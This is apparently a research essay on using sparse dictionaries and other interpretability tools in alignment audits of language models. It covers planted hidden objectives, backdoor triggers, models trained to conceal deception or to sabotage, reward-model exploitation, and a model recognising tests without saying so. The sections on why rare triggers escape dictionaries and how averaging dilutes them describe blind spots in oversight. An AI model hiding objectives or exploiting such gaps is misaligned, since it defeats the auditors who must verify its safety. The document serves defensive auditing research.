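### Which forecasts hold up

The prediction that language models superpose features in the residual stream looks safe. It is based on the number of tokens and neuron outputs that have to share a few thousand dimensions, and it would still hold if half of those tokens and outputs turned out to be redundant.

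It was a mistake to extend that prediction to neurons. The toy networks store a fixed list of features in a layer too narrow for them, whereas an MLP block computes new properties in a layer several times wider than the residual stream. We can't infer how many features one block has to compute from how rare they are in text. If independent labelling confirms Cammarata's 90% figure, unrelated features do not widely share neurons in large models, although rare features could still share neurons without changing the figure much.

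It is still unclear whether a model is wide enough for all its features, because the answer depends on k. For a million features, k ln(n/k) is about 1,700 if k is 200 and about 25,000 if k is 4,600. The residual stream of Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 dimensions, which is between these two values.

For neurons, a useful test is to count how many distinct functions each one has on increasingly varied text, using a fixed rule for what counts as one function and scoring positive and negative activations separately. If the count levels off, the neurons have as few functions as they appear to. If it keeps rising as gibberish, jailbreaks and unfamiliar languages are added, the neurons also respond to rare features that the earlier text didn't contain. Running the same procedure on a copy of the model with random weights would show how much of the result comes from the text alone.

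An MLP block lets us test dictionary methods on something close to known features in a real model. Its output is a sum of thousands of known vectors, one per neuron, each multiplied by that neuron's known activation. Someone could train a sparse autoencoder on the outputs alone and check how many of the neurons' vectors it finds. Finding most of them would mean that two very different methods give largely the same features. If the autoencoder instead found other directions that were sparser and just as easy to describe, the neurons would look less like the model's basic units.

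If the dictionary found nothing recognisable, crowding could be the reason. With 4,600 of 21,504 neurons active, k ln(n/k) is about 7,100, more than the 5,376 available dimensions, so a dictionary might fail here even if every neuron had exactly one function. Repeating the test with the same activations but random output vectors would show whether crowding alone could cause the failure.

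## Relying on a dictionary in an audit of a frontier model

Before releasing a new model, some AI companies run an alignment audit, in which people or AI agents search the model for hidden objectives and other unwanted behaviour. If an auditor using a sparse dictionary finds a suspicious latent, such as one that seems to represent deceiving the user, they can test the suspicion by other means. It therefore matters little whether the latent matches a feature exactly. If the auditor finds no suspicious latent, they have nothing further to test, and the result is reassuring only if the dictionary would probably have revealed a problem if there were one. That depends on how well the dictionary recovers the model's features.

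### Following up a suspicious latent

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized production model at the time. They found latents for deception, power-seeking and security vulnerabilities in code, but warned against reading much into their existence. A latent for lying is not evidence that the model lies, because a model must represent lying to summarise a crime novel.

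It helps to check whether the latent behaves the same way in a model without the suspected problem. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* takes a model that Anthropic had trained to deceive and compares responses in which it concealed something with responses in which it confessed. Forty-three latents still differed after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Without a correction, testing 65,000 irrelevant latents at the 5% level would produce about 3,250 false alarms. But a comparison with the original model showed that the deceptive training had created only some of these differences and had amplified the others from existing patterns of language.

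Auditors can also check whether the latent affects the behaviour. OpenAI did this with a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned responses to the same prompts and estimated how much each latent contributed to the difference. They then steered the model with the top ten latents and graded its new responses. This is a sound way to investigate a known behaviour, but it doesn't show that someone who hadn't seen the behaviour would have found it with the dictionary.

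An auditor who reads only the most active latents can also overlook a relevant one that is in the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The latents for the Los Angeles Lakers and California mattered to the answer but ranked only 70th and 97th by activation. Of the ten latents whose removal changed the answer most, only three were among the ten most active, while eight were among the ten with the largest estimated contribution to the answer. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked.

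### Concept frequency and coverage

Templeton and colleagues also checked which concepts their dictionaries included. They gave the model a concept, took the five most active latents, and had a language model describe each one. A person then judged whether any description was specifically about the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them.

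Frequency explained much of which concepts were missing from the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues took 100–200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the dictionary's training data. The chance of finding a latent for a concept reached 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The table applies this rule to a concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens, such as a rare phrase that triggers a hidden behaviour.

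| Latents | Live latents | Approximate frequency for a 50% chance | How much rarer the trigger is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens | 97 times |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens | 37 times |
| 34 million | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens | 9 times |

By this rule, an even chance of finding the trigger would require about 100 million live latents. If 65% of the latents died, as they did in the largest dictionary, training would have to start with nearly 300 million.

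Recovering the trigger would take more data as well as more latents. In a billion training tokens, the trigger appears about ten times, while a concept at the largest dictionary's 50% point appears about 80 times. Nobody knows how many examples a latent needs, and the number probably depends on how strong and distinctive the feature is. But if the number is roughly constant, as Templeton and colleagues assume for the sake of argument, the data must grow in proportion to the number of features the dictionary is meant to learn.

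The training loss is an average over tokens, so learning the trigger reduces the loss only a hundredth as much as learning an equally strong feature that occurs once in a million tokens.

Even if a latent did learn the trigger, an auditor might discard it as dead. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire for 10 million tokens. A latent that fired only on this trigger would go that long without firing about 90% of the time.

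The rule comes from single-word concepts in one model, so it gives only an order-of-magnitude estimate for other cases. A missing latent also doesn't mean that the reconstruction has lost the concept. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. But an auditor would have to notice the combination, and may not if each latent looks harmless.

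The relevant frequency is how often the feature is active, which can differ from how often a trigger appears. If a model pursues a hidden objective in ordinary conversations, the objective's features could be common. A backdoor is a much harder case because it changes the model's behaviour only when a particular input appears.

Auditors can make rare concepts more common by choosing the training data. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) searched a general collection of web text for passages similar to 9,200 tokens of physics papers. They continued training an existing autoencoder with 16,384 latents on the resulting 13.9 million tokens. Its latents covered more of the rare physics vocabulary than those of an autoencoder trained further on the whole collection. If a search like this made our trigger 1,000 times as common, 13.9 million tokens would contain about 139 examples,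 compared with 0.14 in the same amount of general text.

Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss to give more weight to badly reconstructed examples. For examples with losses L₁ to L_N, the tilted loss is

(1/t) ln((e^(tL₁) + … + e^(tL_N))/N),

where a larger t puts more emphasis on the worst examples. Suppose 99 examples have a loss of 1 and one rare example has a loss of 5. An ordinary average gives each example 1% of the weight in training. With t = 2, the rare example gets 97% of it. In their experiments, this improved the coverage of rare concepts at the cost of less precise latents.

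Both methods help an auditor who suspects a particular topic, but searching for passages similar to known examples is unlikely to find a trigger that is a meaningless string of characters.

### The value of a clean result

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If it does, the audit reveals the objective with probability s, and if it doesn't, the audit never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability of a hidden objective is

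0.1(1 − s) / (0.1(1 − s) + 0.9).

If s is 9%, this is 0.091/0.991, or 9.2%, so the audit barely changes the auditor's estimate. If s is 90%, it is 0.01/0.91, or 1.1%.

These rates are illustrative. The 9% is the share of synthetic features that some of Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders recovered, not the chance of revealing an objective. An objective might involve several features, any of which could reveal it. With five such features and an independent 9% chance of recovering each, s would be 38%, and a clean result would leave a 6.5% chance that the model has the objective. But the auditor might overlook a recovered feature. If the dictionary contains the right latent 90% of the time and the auditor notices it in half of those cases, s is 45% and a clean result leaves a 5.8% chance.

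Training more dictionaries helps less than it would if their failures were independent. The features Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders missed were mostly the rare ones, so dictionaries trained on similar data would probably miss many of the same features. If each had a 9% chance of revealing the objective, the chance of at least one of 25 revealing it would be less than the roughly 90% expected if they failed independently.

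False alarms matter more when the auditor finds a suspicious latent. Suppose the auditor would also find a convincing one in 5% of harmless models. Finding one then raises the probability of a hidden objective from 10% to only 17% if s is 9%, but to 67% if s is 90%. In either case, the latent justifies further tests, and the auditor's conclusion should rest on those tests.

### Auditing games

Researchers can estimate s by planting a problem in a model and asking auditors to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) introduced this approach. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the planted objective as exploiting errors in the reward model, the system that scores a language model's responses during training.

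In the first stage of training, the model read invented documents about a University of Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. In the second, it learned to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor has to discover that the model is exploiting known reward-model biases, not just that it adds chocolate to recipes.

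Anthropic gave this challenge to human teams and later to AI agents. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools won 13% of the time. The agents tended to fixate on early ideas. Running many in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. If a model had a 10% chance of having the problem an audit was looking for, and the audit never raised false alarms, finding nothing would lower that chance to 8.8% at the 13% success rate and to 6.1% at the 42% rate. The real success rates could be lower, because Anthropic developed the agents on the same game it used to test them.

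Interpretability tools and data search were both key to the agents' wins, but the dictionary's contribution depended heavily on its training data. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier agents could succeed with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed when the autoencoder's data left those documents out. This suggests that the dictionary may have served mainly to search for incriminating text. The result also helps with a question that Templeton and colleagues couldn't settle because their dictionary and model had trained on similar data. Here the model had learned the concept, but a dictionary trained without the documents did not learn it clearly.

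Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then trained a new autoencoder on general text only. Giving it to an auditing agent did not reliably improve the agent's success rate, whatever other tools the agent had. The autoencoder had latents for individual biases, such as the one for chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias itself. Training on general text only is the more realistic test, because auditors can't be sure that their training data includes the documents that taught a model its hidden objective.

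Their alternative, the natural language autoencoder, replaces the dictionary with text. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Trained on the same kind of general text, the autoencoder let agents identify the objective without access to the model's training data. The descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study. The autoencoder started from a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the documents, but an auditor of a real model could also start from a copy.

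The choice of layer mattered too. Natural language autoencoders trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model produced text that mentioned individual biases but not reward models. A clean result from one layer may therefore be weak evidence about another, and the same caution applies to dictionaries.

*AuditBench* extends the auditing game to 56 language models with planted behaviours that direct questioning does not reveal. Tools that examine a model's internals can help an auditing agent, but the agent did best with tools that only interact with the model from the outside. Models trained on invented documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations, so the success rates in the Oxford game may overstate how well audits find other kinds of hidden behaviour.

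### Comparing neurons before and after finetuning

An auditor who has an earlier version of a model can look for what changed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare each neuron of a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. They apply this to models with backdoors and to models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely. They also study subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from apparently unrelated data. In these cases they find neurons behind the trained behaviour, and they build auditing methods that identify the behaviour from the weights.

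This approach avoids part of the frequency problem. A trigger that never appears in the auditor's text has no effect on a dictionary trained on that text, but learning the trigger must still have changed the model's weights. The auditor can also examine the neurons without a dictionary. Researchers still disagree about whether most neurons have a single function, but a neuron only has to give the auditor a lead to test.

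The method needs a suitable earlier version of the model for comparison. A model finetuned on one narrow behaviour is an easy case, since much of the change in its weights comes from that behaviour. In a frontier model, the same comparison would include the effects of everything else the model learned after pretraining.

Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their steering worked about as well as trained methods.

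### Detecting a known concept

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether dictionaries help detect harmful intent in a user's request. They expected a classifier using only a few interpretable latents to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

The researchers trained classifiers on activations from Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from different sources. The test prompts included new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, and harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as a request to list synonyms for that text's key words.

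An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, meaning it had a 99.9% chance of scoring a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The best single latent couldn't fit even the training data well. About 20 latents together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

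The dictionary lacked some of the relevant information altogether. When the researchers trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions, the probes scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts than probes trained on the original activations. With the autoencoder trained further on conversations, the gap was 0.039. The gaps on familiar prompts were below 0.003, so a test on familiar data would have missed the problem.

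Harmful intent may not be a single feature or even a simple combination of a few, in which case even a perfect dictionary could have done worse than the linear probe. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a dictionary that doesn't isolate such an important concept is less useful in practice, whatever the reason.

The dictionary did help them find a flaw in their data. One latent seemed to respond to question marks, and it was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this before the final comparison, and the correction probably helped the linear probe as well. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used simpler methods to find similar flaws in data.

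Smith and colleagues gave autoencoder research lower priority but kept autoencoders as one of their tools. Their experiment is strong evidence for using a linear probe when an auditor can name the concept and collect labelled examples. It is weaker evidence about searching for a problem nobody has thought of, because an auditor would have no labels for training a probe.

### Audits of frontier models in 2026

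Anthropic has described its recent audits in the most detail. For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, which reports on the model's testing and safety, it used contrasting prompts to pick out groups of relevant latents. In later work on autoencoders, Anthropic researchers say that reading transcripts through latents is still unwieldy. Even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of latent activations, many of them about syntax or word choice.

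They therefore tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of the conversation before applying the autoencoder. This should suit properties that last for the whole turn, such as the model's general attitude to a request, but work much worse for triggers. If a feature is active on only one token of a 500-token turn, averaging divides its contribution by 500.

Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders in the Opus 4.6 audit. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The autoencoders' written descriptions repeatedly suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

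Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a test without mentioning it. They read descriptions at 50 random positions in each response and flagged the response if any description indicated a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. For comparison, they flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations.

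Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that these percentages don't measure how often the model recognised a test. The descriptions can also contain false details, such as the name of a historical source that the text doesn't mention. The researchers trust themes more when they recur across several positions. In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the method also revealed unstated reasoning about grading in transcripts from the model's training.

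Anthropic has run a blind test of its audit process as a whole. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless models. This is encouraging, but with only three saboteurs tested, the true detection rate could be as low as 37% at the 95% confidence level. The saboteurs had not learned to conceal their behaviour, so the result doesn't apply to a hidden objective.

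The other two leading companies have published narrower uses of dictionaries. OpenAI traced a known behaviour to particular latents. At Google DeepMind, Smith and colleagues recommend monitoring frontier models with linear probes, which takes little compute, though the company has continued to release dictionaries. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for browsing latents, provides descriptions and examples for many of the latents in Gemma Scope 2.

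### Whether auditors should keep using dictionaries

The main argument for dictionaries is that auditors don't have to name the concept in advance. A linear probe for harmful intent won't reveal an unexpected habit of recommending chocolate, but a list of unusually active latents might. A dictionary can be worth using even if most of its latents are imperfect, because a false lead takes some of the auditor's time, while a good one could reveal a serious problem. A latent's activation is also a fixed calculation that another auditor can repeat, whereas a natural language autoencoder can generate false details.

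The argument against using a dictionary is that other methods now do much of this work as well or better. Linear probes are better at detecting known concepts, and natural language autoencoders did better in the reward-model game. Sometimes no internal tool helps. In CHIVE, an Anthropic project, agents had to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, and those with tools for reading activations did no better than those that only read the transcript. Dictionaries can also take a lot of computing to produce. Shi and colleagues report that one open collection took more than 20% as much as training GPT-3.

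A company that already has dictionaries for its model has good reason to search them for leads. If it has to choose where to spend new effort, the results of the auditing games support outside testing, data search and natural language autoencoders over a larger general dictionary. None of the published results justifies treating a lack of suspicious latents as strong evidence that a frontier model is safe.

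### A checklist for auditors

The thresholds below are rough guides. Before the audit:

1. Write down the kinds of hidden behaviour that the audit should detect, and estimate how often each would occur in the dictionary's training data. Multiply each frequency by the number of training tokens to get the expected number of examples.
2. Count the live latents, using enough text to include rare ones. A latent that fires once in 100 million tokens needs about 300 million tokens for a 95% chance of firing at least once.
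3. Choose named concepts with a wide range of frequencies and check which ones have a latent. This gives the 50% point for the dictionary in use, instead of borrowing the one for Claude 3 Sonnet.
4. Compare dictionaries with several values of L0, and use the best estimate of k to check whether the layer is close to its critical width.
5. Train linear probes for a few important concepts on both the activations and the reconstructions, and test them on unfamiliar prompts. A large difference means that the dictionary is losing relevant information.

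Then measure how often the whole process succeeds:

1. Plant hidden behaviours in copies of the model, with triggers of different frequencies. Leave the planted training documents out of the dictionary's data, mix in harmless copies, and don't tell the auditors which is which. If the auditors find all the planted behaviours, it takes 29 of them to show with 95% confidence that the detection rate is at least 90%.
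2. If that many copies would cost too much, add artificial feature directions to the recorded activations at known frequencies and train a dictionary on the result. This tests recovery for thousands of features at once, but not whether an auditor would notice them.
3. Repeat the audit with a dictionary whose decoder directions stay random, and again with no dictionary. If the success rate doesn't fall, the learned directions aren't contributing to it.
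4. Check any suspicious latent in an earlier version of the model and in a randomly initialised one.
5. Remove obvious clues from the test data. In one layer of a chess model, Shi and colleagues report, a board reconstruction score of 0.52 fell to 0.01 once researchers excluded pieces still on their starting squares.

The audit report should give the dictionary's training data, layers, L0 and number of live latents, including the cutoff for counting a latent as live. It should state how many latents the auditors examined and how they chose them. It should give the detection rate for planted behaviours at each frequency, with its uncertainty, as well as the false-alarm rate and the results without a dictionary.

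| Outcome | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| A suspicious latent, and separate tests confirm the behaviour | The model has the behaviour in the conditions tested, whether or not the latent matches a feature |
| A suspicious latent, but separate tests find no bad behaviour | The model may represent the concept without acting on it, or the tests may have missed the trigger |
| A suspicious latent that behaves the same way in an earlier version | Later training probably didn't create it, though the earlier version could have the same problem |
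| No suspicious latent, and auditors found nearly all comparable planted behaviours | A hidden behaviour of that kind is less likely, by an amount the auditor can calculate from the detection rate |
| No suspicious latent, and auditors missed most planted behaviours | The probability of a hidden behaviour has hardly changed |
| No suspicious latent, and nobody measured the detection rate | The auditors found nothing, and the size of any reduction in risk is unknown |
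| No suspicious latent for a trigger far rarer than the dictionary's 50% point | The dictionary provides almost no evidence about that trigger |
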